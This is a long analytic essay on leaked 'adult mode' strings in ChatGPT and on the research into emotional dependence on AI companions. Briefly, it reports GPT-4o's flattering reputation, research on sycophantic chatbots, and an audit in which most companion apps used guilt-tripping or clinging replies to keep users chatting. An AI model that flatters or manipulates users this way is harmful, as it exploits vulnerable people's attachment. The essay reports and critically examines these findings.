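A more accurate headline might not have lost either site any readers. Rony (2025), in *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, tested corrected versions of misleading headlines on 399 people. The corrections added wording that signalled uncertainty, restored missing context or removed emotional language. People found the corrected headlines more credible and interpreted them more accurately, especially when emotional language was removed, and engagement did not fall.

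## From adult language to emotional partner

Android Authority's reporter, who disapproved of people treating chatbots as romantic partners, wrote that the new code held clues that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be "more than just friends with its users". The phrase is a joke, since it usually describes lovers, but it is also a claim about what the company is trying to build.

Other sites made similar claims. UNILAD Tech wrote of a "more adult relationship", and Claire asked whether AI would affect relationships between people. Android Authority's original article said only that OpenAI had "shown interest in leaning into" people's emotional use of AI, but Claire wrote that the company had "stated publicly" that it hoped ChatGPT would build deeper relationships with users. Neither writer cites such a statement. The closest is Altman's promise in October 2025 of a ChatGPT that could act like a friend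 for people who wanted that.

### The missing argument

Since the strings mention only language, it takes an argument to get from them to a partner, and none of these articles sets one out. It would have to go roughly like this:

1. The setting lets ChatGPT use adult-themed language. The strings support this directly.
2. Such language makes sexual role-play possible, with ChatGPT playing the user's lover. The strings don't mention role-play, and OpenAI could have meant the setting for erotic stories about invented people. The support comes from elsewhere, mainly from the later news that adult mode would allow lewd conversations.
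3. A person who repeats this role-play with a chatbot that remembers earlier chats ends up with something like a relationship. This is a claim about people, so only evidence about users can support it.
4. OpenAI is therefore building a partner. This is a claim about the company's intentions, and the strings show only that it was preparing to permit something on request.

Sexual role-play can become part of what feels like a relationship. The New York Times described a woman, Ayrin, who had personalised ChatGPT as a partner called Leo. She paid $20 a month for a higher message limit and still found it too low. Ayrin fantasised about a partner who dated other women, and when Leo described kissing a blonde on an imaginary hike, she felt jealous. ChatGPT had no adult setting at the time. The NZ Herald, which republished the report, quotes a woman warning, "Don't go too spicy", because the account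 might get banned.

Restrictions on sexual language can also damage such a relationship. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) recalls how the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Users wrote about grief and the loss of a partner, and within weeks the company began restoring the feature. Uncloseted Media's *Queer AI Romantic Partners* describes a similar case on ChatGPT, where Catie Lake, 50, had a chatbot girlfriend called Shadow. When Lake tried to start a role-play, new safety restrictions limited Shadow's replies, and Lake felt as if the relationship had suddenly broken down.

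But many of these relationships began without any sexual language. MIT Technology Review reports that MIT researchers studied a forum for people with AI partners and found that members were more likely to be involved with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT than with one made for companionship, such as Replika. "People don't set out to have emotional relationships with these chatbots," said Constanze Albrecht, who worked on the project. BBC Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* describes Vera, a woman in Massachusetts who had used AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. She and a customised version of Claude later "confessed their love". Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbids sexually explicit content.

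Adult language is neither necessary nor enough to create an AI partner, since many people read or write erotica without forming a romantic attachment. It might have deepened existing attachments, but nobody has measured this because OpenAI never released the setting.

The claim about intentions is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI could allow adult language without intending to build an emotional partner. Evidence of that intention would be, for example, a lasting romantic persona or unprompted messages in which ChatGPT says it misses the user. The three leaked strings contain nothing like this.

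### Why people read it that way

The reading of adult chat as emotional companionship was common well before the leak, and Altman had made it easy by promising friendlier behaviour and erotica in the same post. In the passage, which Malwarebytes reproduces, he mentions acting like a friend in the same sentence as using "a ton of emoji", but readers who went on to the part about erotica could easily connect it with the friendlier behaviour.

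India Weekly's *Could OpenAI allowing adult content blur boundaries between AI and intimacy?* combined Altman's two announcements into one adult companion. It said that OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT "behave more like a human companion", and that verified adults would get playful conversation, emotional responses and erotica. This put the friendly personality behind the age check along with the erotica. The article is undated, but it describes the October announcement and gives the new version's release as "later this year", so it isn't about Naughty chats.

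Three days after Altman's post, Fortune (2025) had already raised the possibility that OpenAI could make money from ChatGPT as "a friend or romantic partner". In December, Becher (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*, wrote that companies were increasingly marketing AI as a companion. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of AI companionship, similarly cites OpenAI's announcement about mature content as a sign that technology companies were quickly legitimising such relationships. This claim is more careful than Android Authority's, because a company can make a practice more respectable without intending to promote it.

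### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI had also just retired GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that many people with AI partners liked best. It had a reputation for warmth and flattery. OpenAI had first tried to withdraw it in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but users protested. Within days, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and agreed to keep the model for paying customers.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, ending a six-month reprieve. It said it had used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers to improve newer models, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. It also said it was making progress on a version of ChatGPT "designed for adults over 18". OpenAI had therefore discussed a beloved model, adjustable warmth and an adult version on the same page four weeks before Android Authority found the strings.

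OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the base was closer to the 800 million people who visited ChatGPT each week in October, the number would be about 800,000. The percentage is a poor measure of how many people would have chosen the model given the chance, because OpenAI had kept it only for paying users. Not everyone who chose it was in love with it, as OpenAI also mentions people who used it for creative ideas.

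Users who were attached to GPT-4o took the news of its retirement badly. Thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live podcast with Altman as a guest. Some users tried to build their own copies through the API, the service for software developers, where the model remained available according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. O'Farrell, in *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, quotes a forum member who had worked with a chatbot partner to design a hoodie as the chatbot's Valentine's present to the member, and had ordered it the day before the announcement. The member wrote that this hurt more than any real-life breakup.

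The strings turned up thirteen days after GPT-4o was retired, when ChatGPT romances were already in the news, so a reporter who had followed the story could naturally connect the two. But the retirement is better evidence against the partner theory than for it, because a company that wanted to become its users' partner would be unlikely to start by removing the model they loved. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the newer model, GPT-5.2, had extra guardrails to discourage the kind of social relationships people had formed with GPT-4o. O'Farrell writes that it stopped saying "I love you". On the podcast, a week before the retirement, Altman described relationships with chatbots as something "we got to worry about more".

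The dates fit two explanations equally well. The more suspicious one is that OpenAI was ending uncontrolled use so that it could later sell a controlled version, with adjustable warmth and an adult setting. The other is that OpenAI wanted to discourage attachment and permit erotica, and saw these as separate matters.

### Warmth without emotional bonds

OpenAI's stated policy treats adult language and emotional partnership as separate. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that ChatGPT's default personality should be warm, thoughtful and helpful "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user".

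Jang notes that people already name their cars and feel sorry for a robot vacuum stuck under the furniture, but ChatGPT also replies, remembers what they said and sounds empathetic. Jang distinguishes whether a model is conscious, which Jang considers unresolvable without a clear test, from how conscious it seems to the person using it. How conscious it seems depends a good deal on OpenAI, which chooses the examples, tone and boundaries to reinforce in the later stages of training. Jang says OpenAI would not want to release a model deliberately shaped to appear conscious, and that giving ChatGPT a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death "would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion".

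This is hard to reconcile with "more than just friends". In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI also describes the assistant in unromantic terms, as "fundamentally a tool". It adds that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override any rule above the lowest level of authority, so choosing a friendlier tone is not supposed to switch off the stricter rules.

But the policy leaves much undecided. Jang was describing a default, and Altman later promised friendlier behaviour to people who asked for it. The policy bars ChatGPT from seeking a bond with users but doesn't specify how it should respond when a user seeks one.

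Adult mode would have made that problem harder to avoid. ChatGPT could write a love scene between two invented characters without expressing any desire of its own. If it played the user's lover, it would have to express desire for that user, which comes close to the "romantic interests" that Jang wanted to keep out. OpenAI could have allowed erotic fiction but barred ChatGPT from playing the user's lover, or it could have allowed both and treated the second as acting. The strings are consistent with either policy. Knowing which one applied would have most helped readers judge whether Naughty chats was a step towards a partner.

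A company's stated aims are also weaker evidence than its products. OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to seek emotional bonds, but people bonded with GPT-4o. Jang acknowledged that training also produces unintended behaviour, and expected people's bonds with ChatGPT to deepen. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* criticised Jang's essay as "too detached and academic" about a problem that already existed, and called for systems to detect dependence.

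Some readers had the opposite objection. One, who signed as Starling, told Jang that people like them "aren't confused about the nature of these relationships" and asked OpenAI to trust its users. Starling suggested age verification to address particular risks "without flattening all interactions". So at least one person with such a connection wanted something like adult mode for the sake of a relationship, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

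### How common is it?

OpenAI's figures suggest that only a small share of messages to ChatGPT are about companionship. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took a random message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and had a language model sort them into 24 categories. Of these messages, 1.9 per cent fell under "Relationships and Personal Reflection" and 0.4 per cent under "Games and Role Play". But people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so these shares would amount to roughly 50 million and 10 million messages daily.

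Neither the personal reflection category nor the role-play category measures romance with ChatGPT. Talking through a marriage would presumably count as personal reflection, and a fantasy adventure as role-play. No category is specifically sexual, so an erotic story would probably go under "Write Fiction". A goodnight message to a chatbot girlfriend might be counted under "Greetings and Chitchat".

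The sample probably also misses more sexual and romantic use than other kinds. Chatterji and colleagues left out deleted conversations, banned accounts and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People having explicit chats had unusually good reasons to delete them or opt out, and were more likely to be banned. The researchers also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, though that matters less for a setting meant for adults.

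Anthropic found even less on Claude. Its paper *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations and excluded those in which people produced content, such as stories. It classed 2.9 per cent of the total as "affective", meaning that the person had an emotional or psychological need, and most of those were requests for advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1 per cent.

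That last figure is of little use for predicting demand for adult mode. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage sexual role-play and counted such a conversation only if the user had sent at least four messages, so it would have missed requests that Claude turned down at once. Anthropic also noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, which fits Albrecht's remark that people don't set out to find a partner.

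The shares are far higher where the rules are looser. *State of AI* (2026) analysed a year of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Role-play made up about 52 per cent of the text that open-source models handled there, which the paper attributes partly to these models often having weaker content filters. But role-play covers more than sex and romance. Across all models, nearly 60 per cent of role-play text was about games, and 15.4 per cent was labelled "Adult". If open-source models had the same mix, adult role-play would be about 8 per cent of their text.

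OpenAI's models were used very differently on the same service. By late 2025, programming and technology each accounted for 29 per cent of their text, and role-play and casual chat had fallen considerably. Users who wanted role-play were turning to open models, and the share of all role-play text handled by closed models such as OpenAI's fell from about 70 per cent in May to 42 per cent by the autumn. Some of that traffic might have come to ChatGPT had OpenAI allowed it, although OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and enthusiasts, who are hardly representative of ChatGPT's users.

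On Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, intimacy is the norm. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that only 5 per cent of the popular chatbots it examined had descriptions of a non-intimate relationship. One of these, "happy awkward family", had more than 35 million interactions. Most of the other descriptions were openly intimate or hinted at intimacy. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* identifies intimate role-play and making up stories as the platform's two main uses. But a bot's description shows only what its creator offered, not what each user did with it.

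The method of counting can change the answer even for one product. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) looked at the role people gave ChatGPT in each turn of a conversation. People treated it as an adviser in 47.6 per cent of turns, an assistant in 38.1 per cent and a companion in 14.2 per cent, and the companion role grew over time. The companion share is several times the figure from Chatterji and colleagues, but both could be right, because someone who chats about football as if to a friend is treating ChatGPT as a companion without discussing relationships. The participants may also have differed from ordinary users.

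Surveys give even higher figures because they count people rather than messages. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) asked respondents how often they used chatbots for emotional support, and separately for role-play, on a scale from "Never" to "Very often". Anyone who has done either even once can choose an answer other than "Never". O'Farrell, citing the AI Security Institute, writes that one in three British adults uses AI for emotional support or social interaction. If a third of users devoted 6 per cent of their messages to these uses, they would make up only 2 per cent of all messages.

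Counting what people write about online is a riskier way to measure how they use AI. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from Reddit, Quora and articles, where people are much more likely to describe a chatbot romance than a request to shorten an email.

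This evidence makes "partner" a poor description of what most people do with ChatGPT, and it gives little reason to think OpenAI was responding to what its typical user wanted. But it doesn't show that adult mode would have stayed a minority interest, because OpenAI collected its figures while its rules banned explicit role-play.

### What people with AI partners wanted

People who already had an AI partner on ChatGPT were the obvious audience for a more intimate version. In *People in romantic relationships with AI want more than just 'smut'*, Gutierrez Chavez reported that some of them were waiting for the delayed adult mode and just wanted grown-up conversations.

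Users' public posts give a similar impression. Fabes gathered 5,504 posts from Reddit forums about AI companions and used three language models to classify them. Only 45 per cent concerned the writer's relationship with their own bot. Among the 970 of these that were mainly about the relationship itself, companionship and romance each accounted for about 46 per cent, and sexual content for 8 per cent. The true share for sex may well be higher, because Fabes found the posts by searching for non-sexual phrases such as "soulmate" and "bond with", and people may not want to describe their sex lives on a public forum, even under a pseudonym.

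O'Farrell's interview with a woman who calls herself Rae shows that such a relationship can also include help with family life. Rae first used ChatGPT for taxes and divorce papers, then for skincare and diet advice. She says she never told it to act as a boyfriend, but over time it became "Barry". It planned the family's meals and budget and routed their trips past the one restaurant chain where her autistic son will eat. Her children send Barry questions through her. In one conversation Barry proposed, and she accepted.

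O'Farrell asked Rae whether it bothered her that Barry rarely disagreed. Rae answered that her children, finances, customers and government already challenged her enough, and that she wanted a partner she could relax with. Sex was part of this, and she valued the absence of pressure, since Barry was never disappointed when she wasn't in the mood.

Rae is one volunteer from a forum that vets anyone who wants to post, and she prepared some of her answers with Barry's help. The forum had over 35,000 members when O'Farrell wrote about it, up from 5,300 in July 2025, as reported by Information Age, but members are not necessarily in a relationship with a chatbot and may only be interested in the subject. People whose chatbot romances ended in boredom or embarrassment are probably less keen to give interviews.

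Some members also resent the way outsiders discuss them. BU News Service's *Are AI relationships misunderstood?* quotes Storm, a literature graduate with an AI partner, who compares the criticism to an old complaint that novels would "turn women into idiots who can't tell reality from fiction". Storm has a point about the tone of some coverage, including Android Authority's "or worse", but her comparison doesn't address the separate worry about people who find an attachment hard to give up.

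Rae and Barry said "olive juice" to each other because she feared "I love you" would be flagged. A setting for "spicier, adult-themed language" might not have helped them, since "I love you" is neither spicy nor adult-themed.

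## The fear of emotional dependence

Enjoying an AI partner, as Rae does, is different from being emotionally dependent on one. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or closeness in a way that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* uses a questionnaire that combines signs of problematic technology use, such as loss of control, relapse and distress when stopping, with a one-sided sense of intimacy. The researchers warn that a high score is not a diagnosis.

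Critics of adult mode expected erotica to make more people dependent in this sense, and OpenAI's own advisers agreed with them.

### The warnings

A month before the leak, Clarke reported in The Observer that critics thought the adult feature could intensify emotional reliance among vulnerable users. This claim is about people who are already at risk, not ChatGPT's users in general.

OpenAI received similar advice in private in January 2026, when it briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, made up of eight researchers and experts, on its plans for adult mode. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, all of them objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member pointed to ChatGPT users who had died by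 suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said the company might end up with a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already made clear to the council that it intended to go ahead.

The Journal published its account of the January meeting in March, after the leak, so Android Authority's reporter and the writers who followed could not have known that OpenAI's advisers shared their unease about attachment. The phrase "or worse, a romantic partner" came without a supporting argument, which the council's objection would have provided.

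Some retellings made the story more dramatic. The Decoder's headline attributes the "sexy suicide coach" remark to the advisers as a group, though only one member of the group made it. Its opening sentence also mentions a unanimous vote, whereas Engadget describes a unanimous warning. The deaths only partly support the member's point. They suggest that people in crisis can become dangerously attached to ChatGPT, but they can't show that adult mode would have made such attachments worse, because OpenAI had not released it when they happened.

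According to 9News' *ChatGPT is about to get a lot hornier*, council member Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist, had already said on the record that OpenAI did not consult her about erotica, which Altman announced the day after the company unveiled the council. She doubted that "technical fixes alone" could address mental-health risks and called for continuing expert oversight. Some OpenAI employees also had concerns, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the displacement of real-world relationships.

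### How dependence might develop

The reported warnings include little explanation of how erotic chat would lead to dependence. Researchers and critics have described parts of the process elsewhere, and their accounts together suggest the rough outline below.

Someone starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings. It is available at any hour, agrees with most of what they say, remembers some of it and adapts to their tastes. Talking is easy, so they disclose more. Adult mode would add sexual pleasure to these conversations. The Next Web's *When the machine asks you to stay* (2026) describes a system that escalates when the user engages and never refuses as a human partner sometimes must. Comfort and pleasure bring the person back more often, which leaves fewer evenings for friends or dates. Other people, who get tired and disagree, may begin to seem like hard work. As the person sees less of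 them, they need the chatbot more, and the developer may then change the model or remove the feature.

Researchers have tested some of these steps in randomised trials, varying how warmly a chatbot behaves, whether it remembers past chats and whether people discuss personal matters with it. They have also taken chatbots away from people to see how their social lives change. The evidence that heavy use builds up over time comes mainly from surveys, and the best evidence on sudden changes comes from when one company altered its product. None of the trials tested sexual reward, the one step that adult mode would have added.

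### The MIT and OpenAI studies

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in late 2024, when it worked with the MIT Media Lab on two studies, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. One of the researchers described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find."

In a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of subject, which made nine combinations.

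The result that attracted most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. The coefficients in the table show how steeply each outcome rose or fell with daily use.

| Outcome after four weeks | Scale | Coefficient for daily use |
|---|---|---|
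| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

Dependence had the steepest slope, though few participants seem to have been badly affected. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. Participants used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

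The researchers chose the type of chat, but participants chose how long to spend chatting, so the figures in the table are correlations. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month across the whole sample, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The randomised comparisons gave less support to common assumptions. At the same level of daily use, people who typed were more dependent at the end than people who spoke, by 0.07 points compared with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one. This gives no reassurance about adult mode, which OpenAI planned to limit to text. However, the advantage of voice faded among heavy users. The comparison is also harder to interpret because voice users chatted for longer and the researchers adjusted for time.

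Participants assigned to have personal conversations with ChatGPT ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but less dependent on the chatbot. One of their daily prompts was about what they were most grateful for, which is very different from sexual role-play.

In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked at how people used ChatGPT outside a trial. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs such as affectionate language or distress, and collected 4,076 survey answers. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day.

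Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of them saw it as a friend. Respondents chose to fill in a pop-up survey, so they may not have been typical.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of emotional dependence. The Decoder calculated that this was 1.2 million people, though OpenAI called its figures rough. At that rate, only one or two of the trial's 981 participants would have been in this group. An average across the whole trial could therefore look reassuring but give almost no information about the people the council was worried about.

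### Which comes first?

Heavy use and loneliness can go together even if chatbots make nobody lonely. In a hypothetical group of 100 ChatGPT users, 20 are lonely, and chatting has no effect on loneliness. Lonely people have more empty evenings, so half of them become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the other 80. Ten of the 18 heavy users are then lonely, compared with 10 of the remaining 82 users.

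| | Lonely | Not lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 8 |
| Light users | 10 | 72 |

More than half of the heavy users are lonely, compared with about one in eight light users. A journalist could truthfully report that heavy users are over four times as likely to be lonely, but taking away the chatbot would not help any of them.

A survey would produce the same table if nobody was lonely at first, 18 people took up heavy use and ten of them became lonely because of it, and ten of the other 82 became lonely for unrelated reasons. In that case, the chatbot would have done real harm. A third possibility is that something else, such as a breakup, makes people lonely and also gives them more time to chat.

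Fang and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. But someone whose marriage fell apart in the second week might have chatted more and grown lonelier for that reason alone.

Another approach is to survey the same people several times and see which change comes first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn did this over 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that people who increased such use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. Isolation and chatbot use would then reinforce each other. With a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not predict a further loss of connection.

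*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 2,149 people from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, 979 of whom completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent reported using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions. The researchers also asked about events such as breakups. These tended to precede a drop in social connection but not an increase in chatbot use, which makes it less likely that breakups explain the link between chatbot use and loneliness.

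The evidence for a vicious circle therefore depends on a single question about isolation, and Folk and Dunn called their analysis exploratory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn called the idea that lonely people turn to AI "very intuitive" and the reverse effect "more surprising and important".

Research on Character.AI users also suggests that isolation leads people to chatbots. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people with smaller social networks were more likely to say they used chatbots for companionship. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported that users with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Seeking support from companions may lower well-being, but people who already feel worse may also be more likely to seek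 it.

### Chatbots that try to be friends

The best test of the early steps is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied what happens when a chatbot itself tries to form a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, describing feelings or showing a personal interest in them.

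The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it act more or less eager for a relationship. Their scale ran from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (extremely friendly), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

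People found the friendlier chatbots more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth. Attachment, however, grew. People who talked to a friendly version reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the gap widened over the month. They were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

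Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", which researchers also see in addiction, where people may crave something they enjoy less and less. About 23 per cent of participants followed this pattern. The researchers estimated that one more person would develop it for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who had personal chats with a friendly version instead of political chats with a cold one.

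This is the strongest experimental support for the council's fear, but it is far from showing that one person in 11 becomes seriously dependent. The researchers sorted people by whether their ratings rose or fell over a month, so someone could fit the pattern and still easily give up the chatbot. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

Memory had almost no effect, although participants clearly noticed when the chatbot had it. This also complicates the story of a system that wins people over by remembering and adapting, though a month may be too short for shared history to matter. People became most attached to a moderately friendly chatbot, at about +0.5 on the scale, and the most effusive version put some of them off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 stood at 0.28, so ordinary chatbots are already fairly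 close to the most attractive setting.

Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations increased reliance by almost 9 points compared with political ones. This seems to conflict with the lower dependence that Fang and colleagues found, but the two teams measured different things. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, and people have fewer occasions to do that after discussing government policy.

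Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Those who discussed personal matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once.

A smaller trial was more reassuring. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily chats with an AI companion to daily word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people took part for 21 days, and the companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. The researchers could easily have missed a small effect with so few participants, but the result is a good reason not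 to call every daily chat an addiction.

The same summary also describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative replies to keep users talking when they said goodbye. The replies made users feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or described physically holding them back, and these tactics increased engagement. The audit covered companion apps, so it does not show that ChatGPT did the same, but a company could use such tactics in an erotic chat as easily as in any other.

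### Time with other people

Time spent with a chatbot may replace time with friends or time watching television. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship and sharing personal matters at the follow-up. Those who sought companionship at the start also became more intensive users.

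Users who were more involved with the chatbot tended to spend less time with people in person (standardised coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17), and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being. The estimated effect of involvement on well-being by reducing time with people was only about −0.02. The researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so they could not establish that involvement with the chatbot came before the other two. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out by then.

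The study is also less informative about romance than its subject suggests, because only 3.6 per cent of the 331 people still using chatbots, or about a dozen, described their chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner.

A newer experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants altogether for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the services, and the researchers paid participants $40 a week to stay away. Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than those who stopped for one day. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though fewer people answered that survey.

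The effect is small, and more people dropped out of the one-day group. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better, although their general mood did not improve. Still, because the people who stopped were chosen at random, the study is much better evidence of cause and effect than a survey.

Most of the participants did not have AI partners. About 84 per cent said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the participants' conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or talked over ideas with colleagues. Ordinary help from a chatbot may therefore replace human contact even when the user has no emotional bond with it. Erotica might replace less of this contact than recipes do, since few people would otherwise have asked a relative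 or colleague for it.

A chatbot's agreeableness may also encourage dependence. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues. According to its title, sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees with its users, makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. That would support the idea that people become harder work by comparison. Adult mode might have strengthened the contrast, because ChatGPT, unlike a human lover, cannot be tired or uninterested.

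### When the system changes

The clearest evidence of distress comes from Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. Users who had been exchanging sexual messages with their companion suddenly got the reply "let's change the subject". In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) treated the removal, which they did not control, as a natural experiment and compared posts in Replika's online community before and after it. The later posts showed more signs of mourning and poor mental health.

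*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts on Replika's Reddit forum related to mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. This is a fivefold increase, but from a very low level. The figures are for posts, not people, and the most upset users probably posted the most.

In a separate survey of 101 users recruited from Replika forums, where one would expect to find devoted users, De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. The team proposed that users mourned because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual, and predicted similar reactions if a companion became colder or a new feature weakened the bond. On this view, losing sexual content was one of several ways to lose a partner. The grief over GPT-4o's retirement fits that explanation, since GPT-4o had no adult mode.

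The Replika case, often cited against erotic chatbots, shows what happened when a company took the erotica away. We can't tell from it whether the erotica had made people dependent, or whether they would have grieved as much over losing a chaste companion. It does suggest that OpenAI could not have tried out adult mode for a few months and then quietly withdrawn it. Shelving the feature before launch disappointed people who were waiting for it, but nobody lost a relationship that had formed around it.

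### Evidence of benefit

De Freitas also led research with a much more positive result. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes an assessment that this "advances our understanding" of how technology can meet psychological needs. De Freitas was more cautious, noting that loneliness is common among the elderly and young men, and that chatbots for them would need careful design and perhaps regulation.

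A person can feel better after a conversation without being any better off a month later. Kirk and colleagues found that friendly chatbots improved people's mood straight after a chat by about 2.5 points, but the benefit shrank with repetition. A person could reasonably value a pleasant half-hour that did nothing for their long-term health, as people value watching television.

People with AI partners often describe larger benefits. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their relationship had improved their well-being. One described support through the painful end of a close friendship, and some who were already in therapy used their companion between sessions. But one man gave up both medication and therapy after his companion began helping him with stress. It is impossible to tell from an interview whether he had recovered or had replaced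 professional care with something that only felt better.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. Of these, 71 per cent mentioned no harm, 9.5 per cent described emotional dependency or addiction, and 4.6 per cent described some confusion about reality. Only 1.1 per cent explicitly mentioned an AI replacing human relationships. These figures count against the idea that AI romance usually ends badly, though people in a supportive community may keep quiet about their doubts, and those who have left no longer post there.

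Benefit and harm may also occur together. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions improved users' mental health but could weaken their offline relationships. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in AI romances, suggests that a companion can intensify whatever emotional state someone brings to it, with good results for some and bad for others. If so, a trial could find no average effect even if some participants improved and others got worse. OpenAI would have needed to know which users were likely to benefit and which were likely to be harmed, and an age check cannot show that.

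### What nobody has tested

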